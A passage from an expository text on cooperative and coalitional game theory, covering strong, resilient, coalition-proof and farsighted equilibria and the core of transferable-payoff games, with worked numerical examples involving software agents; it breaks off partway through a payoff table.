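*Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* repeats a common criticism of strong equilibrium, that it assumes unlimited private communication. One response is to test only coalitions of at most k agents. A joint strategy that passes is a k-strong equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium when k = 1 and a strong equilibrium when k equals the number of agents.

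The largest k at which a joint strategy passes shows how big a group is needed to upset it. In the protocol example, all-O passes at k = 1 and fails at k = 2. If J yielded 3 only when at least ten of a hundred agents adopted it, all-O would pass up to k = 9. The usual reason for setting a low limit on k is that large groups are hard to organise, but this reason is weak when one owner controls hundreds of agents. A list of feasible coalitions, where one is available, is more accurate than any single limit.

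### Hijacked and unpredictable agents

Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, use a stricter condition called k-resilience. A joint strategy is k-resilient if no coalition of up to k agents can benefit even one of its members by deviating. They count deviations that harm some of the deviators because one agent may have hijacked the others, threatened them or promised them a share of its gain. *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) notes that every k-resilient equilibrium is also k-strong, and that both are the same as Nash equilibrium when k = 1.

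Halpern's game illustrates the difference. Suppose players 1 and 2 choose 1 and get 2 each, while player 3 chooses 0 and gets nothing. This is a strong equilibrium. But if players 2 and 3 swap choices, player 3 gets 2 and player 2 gets nothing. Player 2 would not agree to the swap, but player 3 could force it by taking control of player 2, so the outcome is not 2-resilient.

Some agents may also behave unexpectedly. Abraham and colleagues mention faulty computers, irrational users and people who share files on peer-to-peer networks even though they get nothing in return. They call a joint strategy t-immune if no set of up to t agents can lower anyone else's payoff.

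Their condition of (k,t)-robustness covers both self-interested coalitions and unpredictable agents. Let C be a coalition of at most k agents, and let T be a separate set of at most t agents that can do anything. A joint strategy is (k,t)-robust if, for every such C and T and whatever T does, no member of C gets more when C deviates jointly than when C follows the strategy. With t = 0, this is k-resilience. The condition rules out only the coalition's incentive to deviate, so an analyst who also wants to protect the remaining agents from harm should check t-immunity.

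In the protocol example, all-J is (2,1)-robust and 1-immune, because if one agent behaves arbitrarily, the other two still get 3 each from J, the most they could get. But if two agents behave arbitrarily and both use O, the third gets 0 from J and would do better with O, so all-J is neither (1,2)-robust nor 2-immune. Testing only for strong equilibrium can miss a strategy's weakness to faulty agents. If J worked only when all three agents used it, all-J would still be a strong equilibrium, but a single faulty agent would leave the other two with nothing.

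Few games have joint strategies that pass such strict tests, but designers can sometimes build a game that does. Abraham and colleagues did so for secret sharing, where each of n agents holds a piece of a secret and any m pieces reveal it. An agent would like to collect the others' pieces and withhold its own. In one version of their protocol, a trusted mediator sends out new pieces in every round. These encode the real secret with probability α and are otherwise decoys. The agents can't tell which they have until everyone has shared. If an agent withholds its piece in a decoy round, the others stop and nobody learns the secret.

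Suppose an agent values the secret at 1 if everyone learns it, at most 2 if only some agents do, and 0 if nobody does. Withholding then yields at most 2α on average, so sharing is at least as good when α is at most one half. The argument applies to any coalition with fewer than m members, since m members could recover the secret by themselves. The researchers also show how the agents can replace the mediator with cryptography, though this introduces a small probability of error.

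### When strong equilibria exist

No general theorem guarantees a strong equilibrium the way Nash's theorem guarantees a Nash equilibrium. The best-known positive results concern congestion games, in which agents choose resources and the payoff from each resource depends only on how many agents use it. According to Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, Ron Holzman and Nissan Law-Yone found in 1997 that if each agent picks a single resource and a resource's payoff never rises as more agents use it, every Nash equilibrium in pure strategies is also a strong equilibrium.

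To see why, suppose the agents are in a Nash equilibrium and a coalition changes servers. If some server ends up with more users than before, at least one member has moved there. That member is no better off than if it had moved there alone, which in a Nash equilibrium would have gained it nothing, so it has not gained. If no server ends up with more users, none ends up with fewer either, because the total number of users is constant. The members have then only traded places, so any gain to one is offset by losses to others, and they can't all have gained.

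This guarantee covers only pure deviations. Suppose a fast server is worth 5 to a lone user and 2 to each of two users, while a slow server is worth 1 to a lone user and 0 to each of two users. Each agent prefers the fast server whatever the other does, so both use it and get 2 each. No pure joint change benefits both. But if a shared coin decides which of them moves to the slow server, each expects 3. Even without a shared coin, each expects 2.25 if both move independently with probability one quarter. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz confirm that a correlated strong equilibrium may not exist in such games, even with two agents and two options.

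The guarantee can also fail when an agent needs several resources at once. Holzman and Law-Yone traced this failure to a pattern in which one option uses two resources together, another uses the first without the second, and a third uses the second without the first. A strong equilibrium always exists if the available options don't contain this pattern, but if they do, some combination of rising costs and individual restrictions leaves the game without one.

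A different argument applies when extra users make a resource more attractive, as with protocol J. If all the agents have the same options, they can all choose the one that is best when everyone uses it. No coalition can improve on that, which is why all-J passes. Other Nash equilibria may still fail, as all-O does. When the agents have different options, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz assign agents to resources in stages. They find the resource that would give the highest payoff if every remaining agent able to use it did so, assign those agents to it, and repeat with the rest. Strong equilibria in these single-resource games are also stable against correlated deviations.

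A congestion game may have no strong equilibrium if crowding raises the cost of some resources and lowers the cost of others. Holzman and Monderer (2014), in *Strong equilibrium in network congestion games*, describe two drivers who choose between two roads. The first road has a cost of 0 for one driver and 2 each for two, while the second has a cost of 3 for one driver and 1 each for two. In the only Nash equilibrium, both drivers take the first road at a cost of 2 each, but they could lower this to 1 each by switching to the second road together. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma and has no strong equilibrium.

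Other results apply to agents that choose quantities, such as prices or amounts of computing power. *On the Existence of Strong Nash Equilibria* (Nessah and Tian, 2009 working paper, published in a journal in 2014) requires each agent's range of choices to be convex and compact, roughly a continuous range that includes its end points. Payoffs must be continuous and concave, so that the payoff from an average of two choices is never below the average of their payoffs. The paper also requires coalition consistency, which defines a coalition's best response as one that maximises a weighted sum of its members' payoffs. For some fixed choice of weights, and whatever the agents are currently doing, a single joint strategy must contain a best response for every coalition.

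Suppose two agents contribute computing power to each other's work. Each starts with a payoff of 1, and contributing x raises the other agent's payoff by x and lowers the contributor's own by x². If contributions can be anything from 0 to 2, each agent acting alone contributes nothing, and both get 1. They would both get 1.25 by contributing one half each, so contributing nothing is not a strong equilibrium. Now suppose the operator requires a minimum contribution of one half. Each agent acting alone contributes the minimum, which also maximises the pair's total payoff. One half each is therefore the best response for all three coalitions (each agent alone and the pair), and it is a strong equilibrium.

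Liu (2024), in *Variational inequalities, Ky Fan minimax inequality, and strong nash equilibria*, generalises the theorem to games in which the choices open to one agent can depend on what the others do. *Applications of Variational Analysis to Strong Nash Equilibria* (2025) gives a simpler check for games with convex costs. A joint strategy passes if every coalition has at least one member whose cost no joint change could reduce. An analyst can establish this from the slopes of the cost functions at the proposed point. The check can miss strong equilibria. For example, with the minimum contribution in place, contributions of one half each are stable but fail the check, because each agent in the pair would gain if the other contributed more.

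## Checking whether the deviating group would itself hold together

Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not a strong equilibrium because both agents would gain by switching to cooperation together, although neither would stick to it. Agents that can't make binding agreements have little reason to expect such a switch to last, so it is a weak objection to mutual defection. Coalition-proof equilibrium, which Bernheim and colleagues introduced, disregards such deviations. A companion paper, *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1987), applies it to competing firms' output, attempts to keep rivals out of a market, and cooperation in games with a fixed end.

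### The definition, one agent at a time

The definition is recursive, so the test for a group uses the results of the same test for smaller groups. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, state it in terms of deviations and prove that their version selects the same equilibria as the original when agents randomise independently. Their version has three parts.

1. Any deviation by a single agent is self-enforcing.
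2. A deviation by a larger coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group inside the coalition has a further self-enforcing deviation that benefits all of that group's members.
3. A joint strategy is a coalition-proof equilibrium if no coalition has a self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its members.

As in the test for strong equilibrium, everyone outside the deviating group keeps the same strategy.

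With one agent, a strategy passes if the agent can't do better.

With two agents, a joint deviation is self-enforcing if neither agent would gain by changing its strategy again, so the deviation must lead to a Nash equilibrium. A joint strategy therefore withstands every self-enforcing deviation if it is a Nash equilibrium and no other Nash equilibrium gives both agents more. Every finite two-agent game has such a joint strategy, because the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff qualifies.

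With three agents, the analyst first checks that no single agent can gain by deviating from the proposed joint strategy. Next, the analyst fixes each agent's strategy in turn and treats the other two as playing a two-agent game. The proposal fails if that smaller game has a Nash equilibrium that both of them prefer. A joint move by all three counts against the proposal only if no single agent or pair would then deviate from the new joint strategy. With four agents, the analyst also checks every trio.

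Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma passes, because the game has no other Nash equilibrium for the pair to move to. In the three-agent protocol game, "everyone keeps O" still fails. If two agents adopt J, each gets 3, the highest payoff in the game, so neither has a reason to switch back. "Everyone adopts J" is a strong equilibrium, and every strong equilibrium passes because it leaves no group a profitable deviation, self-enforcing or not.

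In another game from Moreno and Wooders, two agents can undo a plan made by all three. Each agent chooses L, C, R or D. If all choose L, agent 1 gets 2 and the others get nothing. If all choose C, agent 2 gets the 2 instead, and if all choose R, agent 3 does. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 start with C, R and L respectively, which gives everyone 0. They could instead agree to all play whichever of L, C or R a shared random draw picks, and each would then expect two thirds. But whenever the draw picks C, agents 1 and 3 can both switch to D, in which case they get 1 each and agent 2 loses 2. The three-agent plan is therefore not self-enforcing, and the starting point passes the check.

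However, no single agent could gain by disobeying the draw. If the operator blocked private contact between pairs but left a channel open to all three, the plan would hold, so the starting point would fail.

### Three-player matching pennies

Allowing correlated strategies changes the results for some games. In Moreno and Wooders's main example, three agents each choose heads or tails. If all three choices match, agents 1 and 2 get 1 each and agent 3 gets −2. Otherwise, agents 1 and 2 get −1 each and agent 3 gets 2. The game has three Nash equilibria, and agents 1 and 2 can both gain by deviating together from any of them.

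| Nash equilibrium | Payoffs to 1, 2 and 3 | Joint deviation by 1 and 2 | New payoff to 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 choose heads, 3 chooses tails | −1, −1, 2 | Both choose tails | 1 each |
| 1 and 2 choose tails, 3 chooses heads | −1, −1, 2 | Both choose heads | 1 each |
| Each tosses a private coin | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | Both choose heads | 0 each |

All three deviations are self-enforcing. In the first two, agents 1 and 2 get their highest possible payoff. In the third, agent 3 is still tossing a coin, so neither of the others can expect more than 0, whatever it does. A coalition-proof equilibrium in independent strategies must be a Nash equilibrium, so this game has none.

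Now suppose agents 1 and 2 watch the same coin and both follow it, while agent 3 tosses its own. All three match half the time, and each agent's expected payoff is 0. If agent 1 or 2 departs from the shared coin, the pair loses for certain. Agent 3 does equally well with heads or tails. Agents 1 and 2 can't do better against agent 3's fair coin by changing their plan together, and neither can form a profitable coalition with agent 3, because agent 3's interests are exactly opposed to theirs.

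No coalition can gain by deviating from this agreement, even if its members use shared randomness, so the agreement is a strong correlated equilibrium. It is also the game's only coalition-proof correlated equilibrium, the version of coalition-proof equilibrium that allows shared randomness in both agreements and deviations.

Allowing correlation can also stop an equilibrium from being coalition-proof. Suppose two firms are deciding whether to enter a market that can support only one. If both enter, each gets −2. If only one enters, it gets 1 and the other gets −1. If neither enters, both get 0. When each enters with probability one half, both expect −0.5. This equilibrium is coalition-proof as long as the firms randomise independently, because neither of the other two Nash equilibria is better for both. Moreno and Wooders then let the firms announce their intentions first. Each announces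 "enter" with probability three quarters. If the announcements differ, the firms follow them. If they match, each firm enters with probability one half. Both now expect about −0.31, and neither gains by departing from the scheme. The firms don't need a shared coin, because their own random announcements have the same effect.

The timing of communication also matters. Moreno and Wooders imagine a mediator who draws a joint strategy and sends each agent its instruction in a sealed envelope. A coalition deviates by handing its unopened envelopes to a second mediator, who issues new instructions. In an earlier definition by Ezra Einy and Bezalel Peleg, agents consider deviations after reading their instructions.

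The two definitions give different results in the game of Chicken. If both agents yield, each gets 6. If only one yields, it gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither yields, both get nothing. One mediator picks equally often among the three outcomes in which at least one agent yields, so each agent expects 5. A second mediator has both yield half the time and each agent yield alone a quarter of the time, so each expects 5.25. Before opening their envelopes, both agents prefer the second mediator. Afterwards, an agent told not to yield expects 7 and would refuse to switch. The first mediator's scheme therefore passes Einy and Peleg's test but fails Moreno and Wooders's.

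### When a coalition-proof equilibrium exists

Moreno and Wooders give a sufficient condition for a coalition-proof equilibrium to exist. They repeatedly remove strictly dominated strategies from the game until none is left. If a joint strategy built from the remaining strategies gives every agent at least as much as any other such joint strategy, it is coalition-proof. The condition works for both independent and correlated strategies.

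The proof works because a self-enforcing deviation by two or more agents can't bring back a removed strategy. If it did, at least one member would gain by replacing that strategy. Every self-enforcing group deviation therefore stays within the remaining strategies, where no alternative gives any agent a higher payoff.

If only one joint strategy remains, it passes automatically. Mutual defection is one example. Another is sharing the fast server in the earlier two-agent game, even though both agents would do better on average if a coin toss decided which of them moved to the slow server. That deviation would not hold together, because the agent sent to the slow server would gain by returning to the fast one.

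When the condition doesn't hold, a game with three or more agents may have no coalition-proof equilibrium, even with correlated strategies. Moreno and Wooders show this with a game in which any two agents can secure 3 for one of them and 2 for the other, whatever the third does. The total payoff is never more than 5, so the agent with the lowest payoff in any agreement gets at most 5/3. Another agent always has reason to team up with it. The agent with the lowest payoff then gets 2, its partner gets 3, and neither gains by backing out. Such a deviation exists for every correlated equilibrium, so none is coalition-proof.

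### A laboratory test with human players

In *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games*, Moreno and Wooders (1998) had people play three-player matching pennies. Players called Blue, Red and White each chose a circle or a square. If all three choices matched, Blue and Red got $7.50 each. Otherwise, White got $15. Each group played once, after 15 minutes of typed conversation in which players could write to the whole group or privately to one other player. The players were anonymous, so they couldn't credibly promise side payments or punish anyone later for breaking an agreement.

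In 69 plays, Blue and Red chose the same figure 59 times. They won 31 of the 69 plays, or 45%. The expected rate is 50% under the coalition-proof correlated equilibrium, 25% under the mixed Nash equilibrium and 0% under the other two equilibria. Their choices were correlated with each other, but the researchers found no significant correlation between either player's choices and White's.

Blue and Red failed to match ten times, so the equilibrium could explain the data only if players sometimes made mistakes. Judging by the transcripts, four of these failures seemed to result from a last-minute proposal to change figures, and three from a player choosing a figure other than the agreed one. The researchers therefore fitted models in which each player sometimes picks at random. The data were consistent with the coalition-proof correlated equilibrium at an error rate of about 16%. They were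 inconsistent with Nash play, even when the model let different groups play different Nash equilibria. In further sessions, people played three times with new partners, and the estimated error rate fell from 14.5% in first plays to 2.5% in second and third plays.

These results are good evidence that people who can talk will coordinate and correlate their choices. They don't show whether people disregard deviations that would collapse, because Blue and Red always won or lost together and had no reason to betray each other. The equilibrium that fitted the data is also a strong correlated equilibrium, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two tests.

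### Outsiders and later moves

Coalition-proof equilibrium lets only subgroups of the deviating coalition object to its plan. Outsiders can't respond, and members can't leave to join an outsider. *Negotiation-Proof Nash Equilibrium* (Xue, 1999) shows the consequences in a three-agent game that begins at a Nash equilibrium.

| Stage | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 2 | 1 |
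| Agents 1 and 2 switch together | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Agent 3 responds | 1 | 4 | 1 |

After the joint switch, neither agent 1 nor agent 2 gains by changing again, so the deviation is self-enforcing and rules out the starting point. But agent 3 can then raise its payoff from 0 to 1, which leaves agent 1 with less than it had at the start. If agent 1 foresaw this response, it would refuse to switch.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the outsider can see. In Xue's description of coalition-proof equilibrium, a coalition agrees on a plan, leaves the negotiations and never approaches the others. That fits a sealed-bid auction, where outsiders learn of the plan too late to react. It fits less well when agents post prices publicly and can revise them before anyone buys.

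The test for coalition-proof equilibrium also checks only one step ahead. In an example that Xue takes from the game theorist Michael Chwe, three agents each start with a payoff of 2. Agents 1 and 2 can move to an outcome that gives them 3 each, and agent 1 can then move to one that gives them 4 each. The test rules out the pair's first move because agent 1 wouldn't stick to it, even though agent 1's second move would also benefit agent 2.

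In this case the starting point is stable anyway, because the sequence wouldn't stop there. Agent 2 would gain by switching again, which would leave agent 1 with nothing. Agent 3's response would then give everyone 1, and all three would return to the original outcome. Coalition-proof equilibrium thus correctly classifies the starting point as stable in this game, but for the wrong reason.

Agents with foresight can also have reason to deviate from a strong equilibrium. In another of Xue's games, each agent starts with a payoff of 2, and agents 1 and 2 can make a joint change that leaves their own payoffs at 2 but lowers agent 3's to 0. Agent 3's best response then gives agents 1, 2 and 3 payoffs of 3, 4 and 1. The joint change doesn't directly raise the payoffs of agents 1 and 2, so it doesn't count against a strong equilibrium, but they have reason to make it if they anticipate the response.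 Xue then lets agent 1 follow the joint change by taking 4 for itself and leaving agent 2 with nothing, and agent 3 has no reason to intervene. Agent 2 would foresee this and refuse to join the deviation.

Xue's proposed solution, negotiation-proof Nash equilibrium, follows such sequences to the end. A Nash equilibrium fails if a coalition can start a sequence of objections that survives attempts to divert it and leads to another negotiation-proof Nash equilibrium in which all the coalition's members are better off.

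### Farsighted stability

Other researchers drop the requirement that the final outcome be a Nash equilibrium. Chwe's *Farsighted Coalitional Stability* considers coalitions that act publicly, can't make binding contracts and expect others to react to their moves, with no limit on the number of reactions. The basic relation is indirect dominance. Outcome y indirectly dominates outcome x if a chain of moves leads from x to y, and every coalition that moves along the way prefers y to the outcome it is leaving. A coalition's move may make it worse off until the chain reaches y.

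Suzuki and Muto (2000), in *Farsighted Stability in Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare two concepts based on indirect dominance. In a farsighted stable set, no outcome indirectly dominates another, and every outcome outside the set is indirectly dominated by one inside it. This assumes optimistic coalitions, which move if at least one possible chain of moves ends well for them. Chwe's largest consistent set assumes pessimistic coalitions, so an outcome is stable if every deviation from it might lead to a stable outcome that leaves some member of the deviating coalition no better off.

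If the agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma use pure strategies and can move together, both concepts select only mutual cooperation. Suppose both agents in the downloading game are cooperating and A defects. B then defects too, because it can't do worse than the 0 it is getting, and the pair has reason to return to cooperation. A ends with the same 0.6 it had before, so it gains nothing by defecting.

This result is the opposite of the coalition-proof one and relies on different assumptions. The agents must see each other's moves, be able to revise their own, and care only about the payoffs at the end of the chain. If each agent makes one hidden choice, A gets 1 by defecting and B has no chance to respond. Xue's test, which fits that case, allows open negotiation before the game but requires the agents to finish at a Nash equilibrium, so it selects mutual defection.

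The farsighted stable set and the largest consistent set give different results when agents can choose any probability of cooperating. Suzuki and Muto find that when agents can move jointly, each farsighted stable set essentially consists of a single Pareto-efficient outcome. The largest consistent set rules out very little, because it contains every outcome that gives each agent at least as much as it can guarantee itself.

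A farsighted test of how a shared payoff is divided must also specify how much control a departing group has over those it leaves behind. John Harsanyi, who introduced farsighted dominance in 1974, allowed the group to dictate how outsiders divided their payoffs. In *The Farsighted Stable Set* (2013), Ray and Vohra object that no coalition should have this power, and they let a coalition choose only its own payoffs. The change can reverse the results. If separate groups never lose by merging, a division that gives every smaller coalition more than that coalition could secure by itself forms a farsighted stable set under Ray and Vohra's definition. Harsanyi's definition excludes every such division whenever some smaller coalition can earn a positive amount.

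*An Infinitely Farsighted Stable Set* (Chander, 2015) also lets members of a deviating group join outsiders. Two factories and a laundry that suffers from their smoke can earn $40,000 a year by merging. Suppose they agree to split this into $5,250 for factory 1, $9,750 for factory 2 and $25,000 for the laundry. Factory 2 and the laundry can earn $36,000 without factory 1, so they could leave and take $10,000 and $26,000 respectively. But factory 2 could then leave the laundry and join factory 1, taking $11,000 of their combined $15,000 and leaving $4,000 for factory 1. The laundry would be left with the $24,000 it can earn alone, $1,000 less than in the original agreement.

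A test that covers only the first deviation misses this risk to the laundry. Chander therefore counts a deviation as credible only if no other credible deviation would upset it.

That definition is circular, as are those of the farsighted stable sets. An analyst can test one proposal for coalition-proofness by starting with single agents and working up to larger groups, but testing a proposal for farsighted stability requires finding a whole set of outcomes for which the judgments of stability are consistent with each other. There may be several such sets or none. Ray and Vohra give an example where agents can't transfer payoffs and no farsighted stable set exists. They leave open whether one always exists when agents can transfer payoffs. Chander proves existence for three-agent games in which separate groups never lose by merging, and for larger games in which an agent adds at least as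 much to a bigger group as to a smaller one.

It is easier to guarantee that the largest consistent set is not empty. *Farsighted Coalitional Stability in TU-Games* (Béal, Durieu and Solal, 2007) proves this for all games with transferable payoffs. But Chander shows that when every possible division gives some coalition a reason to leave, as in the smoke example, the set contains nearly every division that gives each agent at least what it could get alone.

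For a small system, tracing the likely responses to a deviation by hand may be more useful than computing any of these sets. The analyst starts with a profitable one, lists who could see it and react before payoffs are final, and follows the reactions until nobody wants to move. If some member of the original group would end up no better off, that member has a reason not to join.

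## Dividing a joint gain so that no group leaves

Agents that can sign binding contracts can rely on each other to keep their word, but they still have to agree on how to divide what they earn together. A group of them may refuse a proposed division if its members could earn more under a separate contract. The core is the set of divisions that no group has a reason to refuse.

### What each group can earn

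To find the core, an analyst needs to know the total payoff v(S) that each coalition S can secure by itself. The function v is called the characteristic function. The set of all agents is N, and the empty coalition earns nothing, so v(∅) = 0.

As Serrano explains in *Cooperative Games* (2007), this description of a game omits the agents' strategies and records only what each group can obtain. It also assumes that outsiders can't stop a group from obtaining that amount. If they can, v(S) depends on how the analyst expects them to act.

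A single number can describe what a coalition can achieve only if payoff is transferable, meaning that members can pass it to each other one for one. Money payments between firms come close to this, but compute credits don't if one of the agents has no use for them.

Write xᵢ for the payoff that a proposed division gives to agent i, and x(S) for the total that it gives to the members of S. The division is in the core if

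x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

The equation requires the agents to share exactly what they earn together. The inequalities require every coalition S to receive at least v(S), the amount it could earn by itself. If a coalition received less, its members could leave and divide the difference so that each of them gained. If it receives at least v(S), no separate contract can raise every member's payoff.

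Francis Edgeworth had already described such outcomes in 1881, calling them "final settlements". They don't have to be fair. In an example from the lecture notes *The Core*, two agents can earn 5 each alone or 20 together. The core contains every division of the 20 that gives each at least 5, so one may get 15 and the other 5, even though their positions are identical.

### Three agents with 120 to share

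Suppose three agents with different owners can earn 120 by working together. Any two of them can earn c without the third, and an agent alone earns nothing. An equal split gives each agent 40 and each pair 80.

If c = 60, the equal split is in the core, because no pair can do better by leaving. Each pair must receive at least 60 of the 120, which leaves at most 60 for the remaining agent, so the core consists of every division of the 120 that gives each agent between 0 and 60. For example, a division of 60, 60 and 0 is in the core, but 80, 20 and 20 is not, because the two agents with 20 could earn 60 as a pair.

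As c rises, the core shrinks, because no agent can receive more than 120 − c. At c = 80, this limit is 40, and only the equal split remains. Above 80, the core is empty because the three limits add up to less than 120, so every way of sharing the full amount gives some pair a reason to leave.

At c = 90, for instance, agents 1 and 2 can reject the equal split and take 45 each. Agent 3, left with nothing, can offer agent 1 a payoff of 50 to switch partners and keep 40. Agent 2 can then offer agent 3 a payoff of 45, and the switching can continue. Each offer benefits both agents in the new pair, yet any pair earns 30 less than all three agents would earn together.

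Like the laundry in the earlier smoke example, an agent that foresaw these offers might prefer to stay with the original group, so an empty core doesn't prove that the agents will split up.

### The least core and the cost of stability

When the core is empty, the analyst can still measure how far the best division falls short of stability. The deficit of a coalition S is v(S) − x(S), the total amount its members could gain by leaving. The least core is the set of divisions that minimize the largest deficit.

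At c = 90, each pair has a deficit of 10 under the equal split. Any other division gives some agent more than 40, so the other two get less than 80 and have a deficit of more than 10. The equal split is therefore the only division in the least core. It would be stable if leaving cost any pair at least 10, for example in exit fees or new software connections.

An outside party can also pay the agents to stay together, by offering a sum that the whole group receives only if nobody leaves. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) defines the cost of stability as the smallest such payment that gives the game a non-empty core.

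At c = 90, every pair must receive at least 90. Adding up the three requirements counts each agent twice, so the total payout must be at least 270/2 = 135. The agents earn 120 themselves, so the outside party must pay at least 15. A payment of 15 is enough, because each agent can then receive 45. An operator who cares about the agents' total earnings would pay 15 to avoid a possible loss of 30.

Bachrach and colleagues prove that the cost of stability is at most the number of agents times the largest deficit in the least core. Here the limit is 30, twice the actual cost. The limit corresponds to giving every agent an extra 10, but a pair short by 10 needs only 5 more for each member.

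The outside payment needed to keep every group from leaving can exceed the joint gain. Suppose there are seven agents and seven trios. Each agent belongs to three of the trios, any two trios have exactly one member in common, and a group earns 120 if it contains at least one whole trio. Two separate groups can never both earn the 120, so the agents lose nothing by working together. But each trio must receive at least 120, or it will leave. Adding up these seven requirements gives 840 and counts each agent's payout three times, so the total payout must be at least 280. The agents earn only 120 together, so the outside party would have to pay the other 160.

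The researchers show with larger versions of this arrangement that the cost can grow roughly with the square root of the number of agents. The cost is more limited when a group's earnings depend only on its size and separate groups never lose by merging, because an outside payment equal to v(N) is then always enough.

### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

The threshold of 80 in the three-agent example came from adding up the requirements of the three pairs. The Bondareva–Shapley theorem generalizes this calculation into a test for whether the core is non-empty.

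Serrano suggests thinking of agents as dividing their time among several coalitions. Each coalition S works for a fraction λ(S) of the time, with all its members present, and earns that fraction of v(S). These fractions are balanced weights if every agent's time adds up to 1. With three agents, for example, each pair can work together half the time. Every agent belongs to two pairs, so its time adds up to 1.

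The theorem states that a game with transferable payoff has a core if and only if no such timetable earns more than the whole group would earn by working together all the time. In symbols, every set of balanced weights must satisfy

Σ λ(S) v(S) ≤ v(N),

where the sum runs over all non-empty coalitions. Olga Bondareva published the result in 1963, and Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, reached it independently.

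One direction is easy to prove. Suppose x is a division in the core. Then v(S) is at most x(S) for every coalition S, so the timetable earns at most Σ λ(S) x(S). This sum includes each agent's payoff once for every coalition it belongs to, multiplied by that coalition's weight. Since the weights of an agent's coalitions add up to 1, the sum is the total payoff of all agents, v(N).

The other direction uses linear programming, the mathematics of finding the best value of a linear formula under linear constraints. By its duality theorem, the smallest total payout that gives every coalition S at least v(S) equals the most that the agents can earn under any balanced timetable. If they can earn no more than v(N) under any such timetable, then v(N) is enough to cover this payout, and the payout is a division in the core.

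In the three-agent example, the half-time arrangement earns ½c for each of the three pairs, or 1.5c in total. This is at most 120 only if c is at most 80. At c = 90, the arrangement earns 135, which exceeds 120 by 15. This excess equals the cost of stability, because the cost of stability is the smallest payout that satisfies every coalition, here 135, minus the 120 that the agents earn themselves.

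The test also works when the pairs earn different amounts. In another example from *The Core*, agents A and B can earn 90, A and C can earn 80, B and C can earn 70, and all three can earn 120. The half-time arrangement earns half of 90 + 80 + 70, which is 120. This is no more than all three can earn together, so the core is not empty. It contains a single division, 50 for A, 40 for B and 30 for C. If all three together earned any less, the core would be empty.

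With three agents, the analyst needs only a few comparisons. The whole group must earn at least as much as the three agents would earn separately, at least as much as any pair and the remaining agent would earn separately, and at least half the sum of what the three pairs would earn. Every other balanced timetable is a mixture of these arrangements and the whole group working together.

### Games that always have a core

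In a convex game, agents become more useful to a group as the group grows. Formally, whenever S is contained in T and agent i belongs to neither,

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≤ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T).

In a convex game, as *Cores of convex games* (1971) describes it, the incentive to join a group increases as the group grows. Such games always have a nonempty core. If the agents join one at a time, in any order, and each receives the amount by which it raises the group's earnings, the resulting division is in the core. These payments add up to v(N), the earnings of all the agents together.

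No coalition can gain by leaving. If its members joined in the same order but without the outsiders, each would join either the same group as before or only part of it. By convexity, each would then add no more than it was paid in the original order. These additions sum to what the coalition can earn on its own, so it can't earn more than its members were paid.

The three-agent example is convex if c is between 0 and 60. The first agent to join adds nothing, the second adds c and the third adds 120 − c, and convexity requires that these amounts never decrease. If each agent is paid what it adds, the payments at c = 60 are 0, 60 and 60, which is in the core. At c = 70, they are 0, 70 and 50, which is not in the core because the first and third agents receive 50 between them but could earn 70 as a pair. The equal split is still in the core at c = 70, so a game can have a nonempty core without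 being convex.

An agent's average payment over all possible orders is its Shapley value, a common standard for rewarding agents according to their contributions. At c = 60, it is 40 for each agent. *Notes on N-Person Games VII* (Shapley, 1965) proved that in a convex game, paying each agent its Shapley value gives a division at the centre of gravity of the core's corner points. In such a game, this division is therefore both stable and fair by this standard.

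Claims on a limited resource also produce convex games. Suppose three agents have valid claims to 60, 50 and 30 hours on a computing cluster, but only 100 hours are available. A coalition can count on whatever is left after the outsiders receive their full claims. The first agent can count on 20 hours, the first two together on 70, and all three on 100. If they join in that order and each receives the hours it adds, they get 20, 50 and 30 hours. *The Core* proves that every game of this type is convex, so the agents can always find a division that no group has reason to reject.

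Markets also have stable outcomes, because trading at prices that balance supply and demand gives a result in the core. Serrano describes a theorem by Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf that, as a market grows by adding more traders of each existing type, any outcome such prices can't produce will eventually give some group a reason to trade separately. In a large marketplace of AI agents, competition between possible groups could therefore leave little room for bargaining over prices. This assumes that groups can form freely, which may not be true if the operator limits contact between agents.

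### Choosing one stable division

A core may contain many divisions, and the agents still have to choose one. The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, is the division that makes the largest coalition deficit as small as possible. A coalition's deficit is what it could earn on its own minus what it receives, so it is negative if the coalition receives more than it could earn. The comparison leaves out the whole group, whose deficit is always zero. If several divisions tie on the largest deficit, the next largest is compared, and so on until only one division is left. If the game has a core, the nucleolus is in it.

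Suppose three agents can earn 120 together, agents 1 and 2 can earn 100 without agent 3, and every other smaller group earns nothing. Agent 3 adds 20 to what the pair can earn, so any core division gives it between 0 and 20. The nucleolus gives it 10, which leaves 110 for the pair. Agent 3 and the pair would then each lose 10 by leaving, and any other split between them would reduce that loss for one side. The nucleolus also makes the smaller of the pair's two shares as large as possible, so agents 1 and 2 get 55 each.

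### Fair bargains that a group would reject

In the same game, an equal split gives agents 1 and 2 a total of 80, so they would leave and earn 100 together. A bargain can therefore benefit everyone and still be unstable. The Nash bargaining solution, a common way to select a bargain, maximises the product of the agents' gains over what they would get without an agreement. With transferable payoff, it divides the total gain equally. Each agent in this game gets nothing without an agreement, so the Nash bargaining solution is the equal split that agents 1 and 2 would reject.

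*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives an example in which payoffs are not transferable. The paper is about agents in distant parts of the universe that can't affect or contact each other but may still cooperate through superrationality. The table below lists the payoffs that each agent's choice produces for agents 1, 2 and 3, in that order. Each agent's total payoff is the sum of its payoffs from all three choices.

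| | Favour itself | Favour agents 1 and 2 | Favour everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 3, 0, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2, 2, 2 |
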